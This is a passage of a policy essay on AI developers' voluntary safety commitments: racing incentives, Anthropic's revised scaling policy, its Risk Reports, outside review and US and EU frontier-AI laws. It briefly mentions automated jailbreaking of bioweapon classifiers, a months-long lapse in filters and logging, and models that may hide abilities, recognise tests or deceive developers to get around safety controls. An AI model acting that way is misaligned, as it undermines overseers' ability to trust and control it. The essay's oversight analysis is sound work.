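Let *p* be the chance that the rival will be careful. Being careful is then worth 4*p* on average. If racing against a careful rival is worth 3, racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) on average, or 2 + *p*. Being careful is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which each developer wants to be careful only if it is confident enough that the other will be too.

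If racing against a careful rival is worth 5, the expected value of racing is 2 + 3*p*. This is always more than 4*p*, because *p* cannot be greater than 1. Even a developer that was certain its rival would be careful would do better by racing. In this prisoner's dilemma, both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been careful.

In the assurance game, good evidence that the rival will be careful is enough, and nobody has to enforce anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developers need a mutual promise that each can verify. If each stays careful only while it can see that the other is careful too, neither can race alone for long, so they are choosing between a payoff of 4 for shared caution and 2 for a shared race. This works only if they can detect cheating quickly. A developer that could train a model in secret for a year might still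 get most of the payoff of 5 for racing alone.

Karnofsky objects to the prisoner's dilemma model because some companies would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. That alone doesn't rule out the model, since every player in a prisoner's dilemma is tempted to take advantage of the other. His objection is stronger if these companies also see little benefit in everyone being careful. A company that thinks the danger is exaggerated might value everyone being careful at 2 and everyone racing at 3. It would turn down even a perfectly verified agreement, and only a law or strong outside pressure could slow it down. Karnofsky says he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, though he accepts that other companies' attitudes could change.

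One commenter replied that everybody had known from the start that pausing would look unattractive in the middle of a race. A commitment was meant to prevent the race from getting that far, by convincing all the other companies that Anthropic would keep its word even when this was a bad idea. The commenter compared it to nuclear deterrence. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains nothing by striking back, but its threat to do so may prevent the attack. By the same reasoning, the fact that a pause would be harmful now, after the promise has failed, proves little. The commenter was not sure that a credible promise would have prevented the race.

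A promise to pause differs from nuclear deterrence because a counterattack hurts the attacker, while a pause gives the rival more customers. The promise therefore can't frighten anybody into being careful, but it can reassure a company that is racing mainly out of fear. If a credible promise raised such a company's estimate of the chance that Anthropic would be careful from 50 to 75 per cent, the estimate would pass the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game, and the company would slow down as well.

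A company that is racing to win needs a different incentive, such as knowing that its rivals will speed up if it does, or will campaign for a law that restricts it. A conditional promise includes such a warning, unlike a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do. This is a good argument for conditional promises over unilateral ones, but it depends on rivals believing the promise and wanting what it offers.

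### How seldom the condition holds

Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals are careful. Suppose it has five, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being careful and giving Anthropic strong evidence of this. Although each rival would probably meet the condition, the chance that all five would is only about 33 per cent (0.8⁵). For the promise to have an even chance of applying, each rival would need about an 87 per cent chance of meeting the condition.

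| Number of relevant rivals | Each satisfies the condition with 80% probability | With 90% | With 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |

Only developers that have a highly capable model, or soon will, count as relevant, so the promise is most likely to apply when one or two rivals have reached that threshold, and less likely as more catch up.

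Anthropic may also lack evidence about rivals that are careful. If each of the five had a 95 per cent chance of being careful, but Anthropic could get strong evidence from a careful rival only half the time, the condition would hold in about 2 per cent of cases. Anthropic says in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

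Better verification would therefore help far more than stronger wording. The calculation assumes that the rivals act independently, but they may not. If one law or trusted auditor required the same evidence from all five, nearly all of them might satisfy the condition together, and the chance could be close to 80 per cent instead of 33. Conditional promises would then work best in an industry that already had some common rules.

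Another difficulty is that if every developer promised to match its rivals once they could all show that their models were safe, each could wait indefinitely for the others to go first without breaking its promise. Karnofsky says that if Anthropic achieved strong assurance against catastrophic harm from misalignment, it would be quite public about it and would offer to show relevant parties privately what it could not publish. He thinks that if all the relevant companies did this, promises such as those in Appendix A could do a lot to prevent a race to the bottom. But this relies on companies providing the evidence before they have to.

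Developers could avoid waiting for one another by signing a joint promise that took effect for all of them on the same day. Campos's 2023 proposal was close to this, since it called for reliable enforcement and participation by all the large developers. One of Karnofsky's readers had campaigned for a similar treaty between governments, which would apply under agreed conditions, but thought there was no political support for it.

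### Going ahead because others will

When none of the promises to delay applies, Anthropic may want to justify going ahead by pointing to marginal risk. The RSP has a special procedure for this, which applies if Anthropic determines that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and if its reasons for continuing depend partly on the risk that other developers' systems pose anyway.

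Anthropic must then also use its Risk Report to compare its current and future models and safeguards with its competitors', as far as it knows them, and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out any benefits of keeping its existing models or building better ones, and describe what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers. If marginal risk played a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report, which they normally only receive.

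These rules do impose some discipline. If Anthropic wants to argue that a rival would have done the same thing, it has to publish the argument, and people outside management have to put their names to it. The account of its advocacy would also embarrass Anthropic if it had blamed its decision on the lack of regulation but done little to get any.

But the procedure demands less than the older designs before the company can proceed. METR wanted a developer to exhaust its other options first, including intensive advocacy, but Anthropic only has to report the steps it took. OpenAI may not lower its safeguards if this would meaningfully increase the overall risk, while Anthropic has set no limit on how much risk it may add. One of Karnofsky's readers wanted a rule that kept marginal risk negligible. The same reader noticed that the RSP requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify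 the risks, but does not require it to stop if they don't.

Timing is another weakness, because the same reader could not tell whether the board and the LTBT would reliably have a say when Anthropic used this argument for a model between Risk Reports. Anthropic also decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a "major" role. If it decides that industry-wide risk is not high, it avoids the whole procedure, so it still has some incentive to understate that risk.

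The argument from marginal risk can also excuse every developer at once. If five developers all offer models that would help an attacker equally, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would achieve nothing, even though withdrawing all five would remove the help.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If a rival would have agreed to hold back in return for Anthropic doing the same, the risk from the rival's model was avoidable, and Anthropic should not treat it as a given. Anthropic can show whether it tried to find out if rivals would agree in the required account of its dealings with other developers. As the RSP is written, Anthropic could comply by describing a few meetings. The procedure would restrain Anthropic much more if the board and the LTBT refused to approve any report that omitted what it had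 offered its rivals and how they had answered.

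## Whether outsiders can hold a company to its own plan

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can refuse to approve some Risk Reports, but both are part of Anthropic's structure. Everyone else depends on what the company publishes, what its staff are willing to reveal and what the law requires. Supporters of the separation think outsiders are still better off than before, because a short list of promises that a company means to keep is easier to check than a long list it may abandon. GovAI preferred that Anthropic change a promise openly rather than fail to keep it, and said the outcome would depend partly on how the company carried out the new policy.

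### The Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) keeps the original wording and date of each Roadmap goal that the company has completed, changed or retired, so anyone can compare what Anthropic said it would do with what it later reported.

| Goal | Set | Due | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 19 February | 1 April | Completed by 2 April |
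| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 19 February | 1 April | Completed 29 March; on 5 May Anthropic decided against a follow-up goal |
| First phase of a trial of extreme security | 2 April | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | Completed |
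| Publish policy proposals for the industry | 19 February | 1 July | Completed; Anthropic counts a framework it published in June |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 19 February, reworded 10 July | 1 October | Retired 19 October, with parts undone |
| Beat the bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October |
| Automate the investigation of attacks | By 5 May | 1 January 2027 | Open |
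| "Eyes on everything" | By 5 May | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Achieve most of a list of security improvements | By 5 May | 1 July 2027 | Open; expanded 19 October |
| Proposal on evaluators working inside AI companies | 19 October | 15 December 2026 | Open |
| Proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation for not making one | 19 October | 15 January 2027 | Open |

Anthropic marks six of these goals as completed, one as retired and none as missed. Some of the successes were modest, such as choosing a project, and outsiders cannot read the report on data retention.

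Ten days before the first phase of its trial of extreme security was due, Anthropic moved the deadline back by four and a half months so that the staff could work on its broader list of security improvements. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon. Moving the staff may well have been the right decision, but a company that can postpone a goal just before the deadline will rarely have to report that it missed the goal.

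The goal Anthropic retired is the best test of how honestly the company grades itself. It concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. The company had said it would keep the public text up to date, assess its models' behaviour against the text, thoroughly test those assessments, and regularly check a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the text. It did the first two, but admitted that it had tested the assessments less extensively than it intended. It stopped the regular data checks because they had found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching.

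That may be a sensible use of staff time. But such a check is partly meant to catch changes, so a few months without a finding are weak evidence that the check is unnecessary. Anthropic could have described the goal as partly missed. It did publish everything a reader needs to reach that conclusion, which a company trying to hide the shortfall would be unlikely to do.

### Who graded the jailbreak goal

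The jailbreak goal covered the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. It was to be judged by a report on whether Anthropic's own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of everyone in its bounty programme.

Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result. It tested eight questions from the bounties on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers, for 24 pairs of question and classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

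The 24 results are not independent, since the same eight questions appear three times. But the single tie can affect only one question, so the system must have beaten all three classifiers on at least seven. If it were only as good as the best human, with an even chance on each question, it would have had a 1 in 128 (0.5⁷) chance of winning all seven, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

It is less clear that Anthropic met the goal as written. The reported test did not cover chemical weapons. It also compared the system with the best human answer to each question, while the goal referred to what all the participants could find together, which might include several jailbreaks for the same question. An outsider would also want to know whether the system had any inside knowledge of the classifiers. Anthropic has promised a longer account, but in October outsiders could not check how the answers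 behind the reported score had been graded.

If Anthropic misses a goal, it has to discuss the failure in its next Risk Report. There is no other penalty, though the public can criticise the company and staff who worked on the goal may be embarrassed.

### What the Risk Reports have revealed

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, ten days before the deadline, which was six months after the new policy took effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of its 186 pages, found that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The current Roadmap still has the older rating, in a passage dated February.

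Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in numbered claims, for example that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It then lists ways the case could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. A critic can name the claim that fails, which is much harder with a general assurance that a model is safe.

The August report also disclosed that for eleven months Anthropic had not noticed a gap in the classifiers that guard against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what seems to be the same gap. About 50,000 contractors had access to Claude through a setting meant only for internal use. The setting turned off both the blocking of dangerous answers and the logging of suspicious exchanges, so nobody reviewed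 those exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them poorly. Anthropic wrote that, before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. It later used one of its own models to search what the contractors had written, so outsiders depend on the company for those results as well.

Maintaining these protections is one of the firmest promises in the company plan. But most of the eleven months seem to have fallen before February 2026, while the old policy and its promise to pause were still in force. Since October 2024, that policy had required access controls and monitoring wherever Anthropic gave trusted users a version with fewer safeguards. A system that did not log suspicious exchanges could hardly have met that requirement, so Anthropic probably broke its old policy for months, and no outsider could have shown that it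 did.

The public found out about the lapse, which is a point in favour of the Risk Reports. Outsiders could do little with the information, though. Anthropic has to report such a lapse, but it does not have to withdraw a model, pay anyone or let an outsider inspect the fix.

### Outside reviewers

An external reviewer sees much more than the public does. Under the RSP, Anthropic sends the reviewer a nearly complete report within a week of giving it to the board and the LTBT, and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people working on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how the company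 treated them.

But Anthropic must arrange a full review only if the report covers a model that Anthropic itself believes has crossed the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Since April 2026, the LTBT has also been able to ask for a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the LTBT had not asked for one for the August report and thought it should next time.

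In the RSP's table, however, the company plan in the row on automated research says that Risk Reports will be "subject to external review" and doesn't mention redactions. A reader who relied on the table would expect a review in every such case.

So far Anthropic has gone further than these rules require. It gave METR non-public material for a review of the February report's section on automated research, although it did not believe any of its models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low.

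METR (2026) published two versions of this review on 8 May, the original and an update that reflected changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR, an outside organisation, had examined private evidence, disagreed in public and apparently got the company to revise its text. None of the other checks has produced such a clear result.

The reviews are slow, however. METR's second review came out in November, twelve weeks after the August report, and covered the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. Anthropic could remove non-public information from that review, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. These terms are reasonable for a company with trade secrets, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement about non-public evidence.

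A bad review does not oblige Anthropic to do anything. A reviewer can make it embarrassing for its executives to go ahead with a model but cannot overrule them.

### Staff, auditors and the power to rewrite

Employees are often the only people who could know that a published safeguard does not exist. Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive outside that officer's chain of command. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate and tell the board every quarter about the reports it has received, including those it could not substantiate. In March 2026, Anthropic published an expanded version of these rules, which also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

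Outsiders cannot use this process or see how often staff do. If Anthropic confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it only "may" tell the public. The process helps the company correct its mistakes internally, but the public benefits directly only if Anthropic chooses to disclose a breach or an employee decides to speak out.

The yearly review of procedures has a similar weakness. An outside firm will check whether Anthropic followed its main procedural commitments, but the RSP does not require the company to publish the findings, and it does not say what happens if the firm finds a violation. Because the review covers only procedure, Anthropic could pass it with a badly reasoned Risk Report, as long as the report was complete and on time.

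Anthropic can also change a rule before breaking it, and its board does not need the LTBT's consent to do so. In July 2026 Anthropic began to require a notice of every redaction in its public reports, which helps outsiders. But in the same revision it stopped sending the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised only that at least 200 employees would receive it. The company was growing and had good reason to share some secrets with fewer people, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

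Outsiders can see when a promise has become weaker, but the RSP gives them no means of stopping it.

### California's law on safety frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and makes some of a company's own statements enforceable. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that the law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous year.

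Large developers must write, publish and carry out a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and review it at least once a year. A company that ignores a safeguard it published in this framework is therefore breaking state law, even though no law required that particular safeguard. Before releasing a new model, large developers must also publish a report on its abilities, limits and safety assessment results. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers, adds that these summaries are confidential and that developers have 30 days to report major changes to their frameworks.

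All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. The gap in the contractors' filters does not obviously fit any of these. If it fits none of them, the public learned about it from a voluntary report that went beyond what the state's incident rules require.

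Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For any company that counts as large, that is no more than 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue. The fine alone would not deter a company of Anthropic's size, though several violations could add up and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

Ordinary citizens cannot sue a developer for ignoring its framework, but employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a serious danger. Once an employee has shown a violation, the company has to prove that it had legitimate, independent reasons for what it did, and a court may make it pay the employee's legal fees. This protects employees much more than a company's promise not to retaliate.

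The attorney general does not appear to have brought a public case against a developer under SB 53 so far, but his office has been preparing for more work on AI in general. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* recounts that Bonta spoke to Reuters in early 2026 about chatbots that hold sexual conversations with minors or give instructions for suicide, and about sexualised images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. Unlike these harms, a missing safeguard against a future catastrophe has no victims yet who can complain, so his office would probably need a whistleblower or an admission by the company.

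### Claims to customers and investors

Two older bodies of law apply to safety statements in any document, including a voluntary policy. American consumer law forbids companies from misleading customers about something that matters to their decisions. The Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that advertised a filter it had never switched on. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. State officials can bring similar cases, and in California customers can sue if they lost money or property as a result of being misled.

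A statement about the future is harder to challenge than one about the present. If a company sincerely promised in 2023 to pause and changed its mind in 2026, its promise was not a lie. To win, a regulator would generally have to show that the company never intended to keep its word, or that it kept advertising the promise after deciding to drop it. Vague claims such as "industry-leading safety" are also hard to challenge in court, since few customers would treat them as facts.

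Investors have a stronger claim. When a company sells shares to the public, buyers can sue over an important false statement or a misleading omission in its prospectus, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose investors bought $20 billion of shares, and the discovery of a false safety claim cut their value by 3 per cent. The loss would be $600 million, or 600 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

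This gives a company a strong reason to keep its prospectus accurate. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares in autumn 2026, and Zinner describes how it amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold for automated research. But the law protects shareholders from overpaying. A company could satisfy the law by writing "we may change our safety policy at any time, and our models may cause a catastrophe" in its prospectus, without making its models any safer.

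### Why liability rewards narrow promises

Suppose a company is deciding what to publish about protecting its models from theft. If it states in its legal framework that it will be secure against state-backed thieves by next July and then misses that date, the attorney general has a case. If it writes only that it aims to be ready by then, someone would have to show that it never seriously tried. If it writes that every frontier developer should have this level of security, nobody has a case, because the company has made no claim about its own security.

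All three sentences might impress a reader about equally, but only the first carries a serious legal risk. A careful lawyer would therefore move the most demanding safeguards out of the company's promises and into its recommendations. This incentive grows stronger as the law enforces a company's own words more strictly.

If the company thought it had a 30 per cent chance of missing the July date, the expected fine for one violation under SB 53 would be at most $300,000, which is too little to change what a large developer writes. Such a developer probably worries much more about investor lawsuits, in which lawyers can demand internal emails. SB 53 prevents a company from saying nothing, since its framework must cover ten topics, but the company chooses how much to promise on each.

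Anthropic keeps its legal commitments in a separate document from its RSP. In December 2025, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53, which it had endorsed partly because the law left developers flexibility in how they carry out their safety measures. Anthropic says the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, while laws such as SB 53 define the term with specific thresholds. It also wants the RSP to stay focused on its most important measures instead of covering every legal obligation.

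These reasons are sensible, and a voluntary policy that Anthropic revises so often would also be awkward to use as a legal document. But the arrangement benefits the company, because breaking a promise in the RSP does not by itself violate SB 53 unless the compliance framework contains the same promise.

Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker framework of this kind alongside its main policy. He said the compliance framework had no binding provisions on internal deployment, meaning the company's use of its own models before or without releasing them. That would be a large omission, since Anthropic expects the dangers of automated research and sabotage to appear first inside AI companies. Anthropic sends the state quarterly summaries about its internal use, but these only describe the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both the compliance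 framework and the new RSP as necessary for flexibility.

Legal risk probably did not prompt the separation. Karnofsky began arguing for a new policy in February 2025, months before California enacted SB 53, and the reasons he gave had nothing to do with lawsuits. The compliance framework also came out two months before version 3.0, while the RSP still contained the promise to pause. If Anthropic had used the RSP as its legal framework, it would have faced penalties for breaking that promise, but it could still have removed the promise in February as long as it reported the change.

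Anthropic has not argued for less liability in general. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June, proposed that obeying a federal safety law should not give developers immunity under state law (Anthropic, 2026). Courts could still judge the harm a developer causes, whatever it had promised, so promising less would not let it escape that kind of liability.

### What the old promise was worth to an outsider

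Under version 2.2, outsiders could easily see whether Anthropic had paused, but it was hard for them to prove that it should have. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it replaced the policy, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling out that it had was becoming harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Critics would have had to dispute those judgements without seeing most of the evidence.

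The old policy also contained precise promises, and outsiders did not catch Anthropic breaking those either. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, had left some basic techniques out of other tests, and had not designed its tests in one area to show the safety margin the policy called for. It judged the resulting risk to be minimal. In the same announcement it extended the deadline to six months and said it needed a more flexible policy. The three-day delay was trivial, but a company can easily repeat the pattern of finding its own breach, disclosing it and relaxing the rule.

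By comparison, outsiders have gained a lot of evidence since February. From published documents alone, they can show that Anthropic stopped a regular check on its training data, that its filters failed to cover about 50,000 people, and that a reviewer with private access found one of its arguments inadequate. They could have had much of this evidence without losing Anthropic's commitment to pause. Anthropic published a detailed report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on 10 February, under the old policy, and could have kept publishing such reports.

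Outsiders can no longer demand that the company stop after a bad finding. Suppose a Risk Report in 2027 says that a new model can replace a weapons expert and that a hostile state could probably steal it. Under the old policy, critics could have said that Anthropic had promised not to continue, although Anthropic might have invoked its escape clause. Now they could quote the company's admission that it falls short of what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic could reply that the benefits justify the risk. California's attorney general could not force Anthropic to stop unless it had promised to do so in its compliance framework.

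## Whether recommendations become rules or stay aspirations

SB 53 mostly holds developers to safeguards they chose for themselves. Wasil and others who take the fourth view want lawmakers to choose the safeguards, because they think a company will not do enough alone.

Their best argument is that AI puts people at risk who have no say in whether a company releases a product. A biological attack, for example, would kill people who had never used AI. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model's benefits justify its dangers. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a law on frontier AI in July 2026, he said the alternative was to let "a handful of actors" evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people, according to the Daily Herald.

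A voluntary policy restrains only the companies willing to write one, and they are probably not the ones that most need restraining. A law also applies to developers that promise nothing. A company's board cannot repeal it, and a regulator can demand evidence that the company would prefer to keep private.

Law can also change the incentives in a race. In the invented prisoner's dilemma from earlier, a developer gets 5 for racing against a careful rival, 4 if both are careful, 2 if both race, and 0 if it is careful alone. Suppose a law imposes an expected penalty of *f* on any developer that races. If *f* is more than 1, racing against a careful rival is worth less than 4, so two careful developers have no reason to start racing. If *f* is more than 2, racing against a rival that also races is worth less than 0, so caution is the better choice and a developer no longer has to guess what its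 rival will do. But if regulators caught only one violation in four, the fine itself would have to be more than 8 to bring the expected penalty above 2.

One good objection is that a detailed law might require the wrong tests and safeguards for years. Much the same worry led Anthropic to give up its own fixed lists. Lawmakers could instead require a convincing safety argument and let an agency judge it, but the agency would need staff who could tell a good argument from a bad one. Another good objection is that a national law applies only within one country, which leaves governments with a collective action problem much like the one companies have now. For this reason, Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence. That would be difficult, but governments can at least sign treaties and inspect one another's companies.

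Karnofsky agrees that companies need regulation but doubts that strong rules are coming soon. If he is right, it matters a lot whether a company can make such rules more likely by recommending measures it does not take itself.

### Two routes into law

Lawmakers could require what companies already do, in which case a recommendation would affect the law only once some company has put it into practice. Or they could require what companies recommend for the whole industry, even if no company does it yet.

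In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that he originally thought a safeguard would be easier to turn into law if developers either practised it widely or publicly supported it. He expected politicians to treat voluntary policies as a minimum and go further if they became very worried about AI. Otherwise, the voluntary policies might be the best anyone could get. He now relies more on widespread practice, having seen how much policymakers care about feasibility. He notes that much of the most promising regulation consists of a requirement to have something like an RSP, but he does not think any law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

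Two American state laws and a European code allow a rough test of whether recommendations become rules. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes how the law's requirements could give way to equivalent federal ones. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act.

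| Anthropic recommends that... | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers make a strong argument that their models will not help cause a catastrophe with weapons** | Not required; developers publish their own framework and assessments | Not required; much the same duties as in New York | Partly: signatories go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable |
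| **Security is near RAND SL4 for the most dangerous models** | No fixed level | No fixed level, but the framework must cover cybersecurity | No SL4 requirement; signatories set a goal that covers outsiders and insiders |
| **Developers make a strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage** | Not required | Not required, but developers report on risks from internal use | Partly: signatories must assess the risk of losing control of a model |
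| **Third parties decide whether safety arguments are good enough** | No required audit | A yearly audit from 2028, mainly of compliance | Partly: the EU's AI Office receives the developers' reports |
| **Countries harmonise their rules** | No | Equivalent federal rules can count, but not foreign ones | Common rules within the EU |

The state laws mostly support Karnofsky's observation. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes how much the Illinois law shares with New York's and California's, including what it leaves out of the definition of catastrophic risk. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers must write and follow a framework covering cybersecurity, internal governance, the dangers of using models internally, and how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly defines such a framework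 as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing these risks, but the definition sets no maximum level of risk.

Illinois goes beyond the other states by making familiar procedures stricter. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), compared with 15 days in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that large developers must give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, send them monthly updates, and summarise the reports for directors every quarter. Anthropic already had an anonymous channel and reported to its board every quarter. Lawmakers were therefore asking for something at least one developer had found workable, though the resemblance does not prove that they copied Anthropic.

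The audit is the most important addition, but it is much closer to the yearly review of procedures in Anthropic's company plan than to Anthropic's recommendation that third parties review safety arguments. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a yearly check on whether the developer has complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls for doing so. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its framework without judging whether the framework made anyone safe.

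Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, describes the audits as broader. Its *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors will examine the models' risks and the measures against them. The audits' scope may therefore depend on how auditors and the state interpret their task. The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report. The state can ask for the full report. If it regularly did so and questioned weak safety arguments, the audits could gradually become more like what Anthropic recommends.

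### The European exception

Karnofsky's remark that regulation has not come close to requiring pauses is fair about the United States but too sweeping about Europe. Signatories of the European Code promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets their criteria for acceptable risk, so they may have to hold a model back, which neither state law requires. This commitment is still weaker than Anthropic's recommendation because each company chooses its own criteria.

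Experts drafted the Code while leading companies were promising much the same thing. Anthropic's RSP still included its promise to pause. In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies had also pledged, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. GovAI says company frameworks served as a foundation for the EU's rules, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

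This is the best evidence that Anthropic's old promise was useful to lawmakers. The promise made stopping look like something a serious company was prepared to do. If Anthropic had announced in 2024 that no developer could realistically stop alone, the drafters might have found it harder to ask every signatory to be ready to stop. But they could have reached the same rule from the AI Act itself or from older safety laws, so nobody can say how much difference the promise made.

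On this evidence, lawmakers take up what companies practise, or at least promise to do, faster than what companies only recommend. Anthropic's separation of its own plans from its recommendations is consistent with the first finding if its Roadmap leads to new practices that others can copy. The separation is more worrying for the safeguards that Anthropic moved from its promises to its recommendations, such as security against state-backed thieves.

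The test is small. The recommendations in their current form date only from February 2026, and a legislature may need years to act on an idea. The states also copied from one another's laws, so the laws are not independent cases.

### Recommendations and lobbying

A company can make its recommendations more likely to become rules by supporting actual bills, but it can also call for regulation and then oppose a specific bill, as OpenAI did. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a committee of the US Senate that he favoured an agency to license the most capable AI models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have made large developers write safety plans, undergo yearly outside audits and withhold models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

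In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Opposing state laws is consistent with wanting a federal licensing agency, but a voluntary arrangement is much weaker than the licences Altman had proposed two years earlier.

Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is more mixed. In July 2024 it declined to support the bill unless lawmakers amended it, and one of its main requests was to limit the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred. Lawmakers made many of the changes it wanted. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which does not require developers to undergo audits or withhold dangerous models.

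Anthropic's first position was awkward for the company because its own policy at the time, the RSP, committed it to hold back a model before anyone came to harm, yet it did not want a state to impose comparable safeguards in advance. It reasonably argued that the science was too young for fixed rules. But Anthropic had also described the RSP as a prototype for regulation, and legislators could conclude from its position that even a company with a demanding policy thought that policy unsuitable as law.

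In February 2026, the month it withdrew the pause promise, Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports political candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws. He gave the money personally, so it is weaker evidence about the company than OpenAI's own letters.

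The donation partly addresses GovAI's complaint that Anthropic campaigns less than its own reasoning implies it should, since giving $20 million goes well beyond making statements. But it does not show that Anthropic is pressing for its most demanding recommendations. A developer gives up little by endorsing a law that requires what it already does. Support for a bill that required SL4 security, or let an agency reject a safety argument, would be better evidence, because Anthropic would have to change its own conduct if the bill passed.

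### How companies kept their promises to the White House

Companies might still follow recommendations that do not become law. The closest evidence comes from eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI companies, beginning in July 2023. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect unreleased model weights and report publicly on safety.

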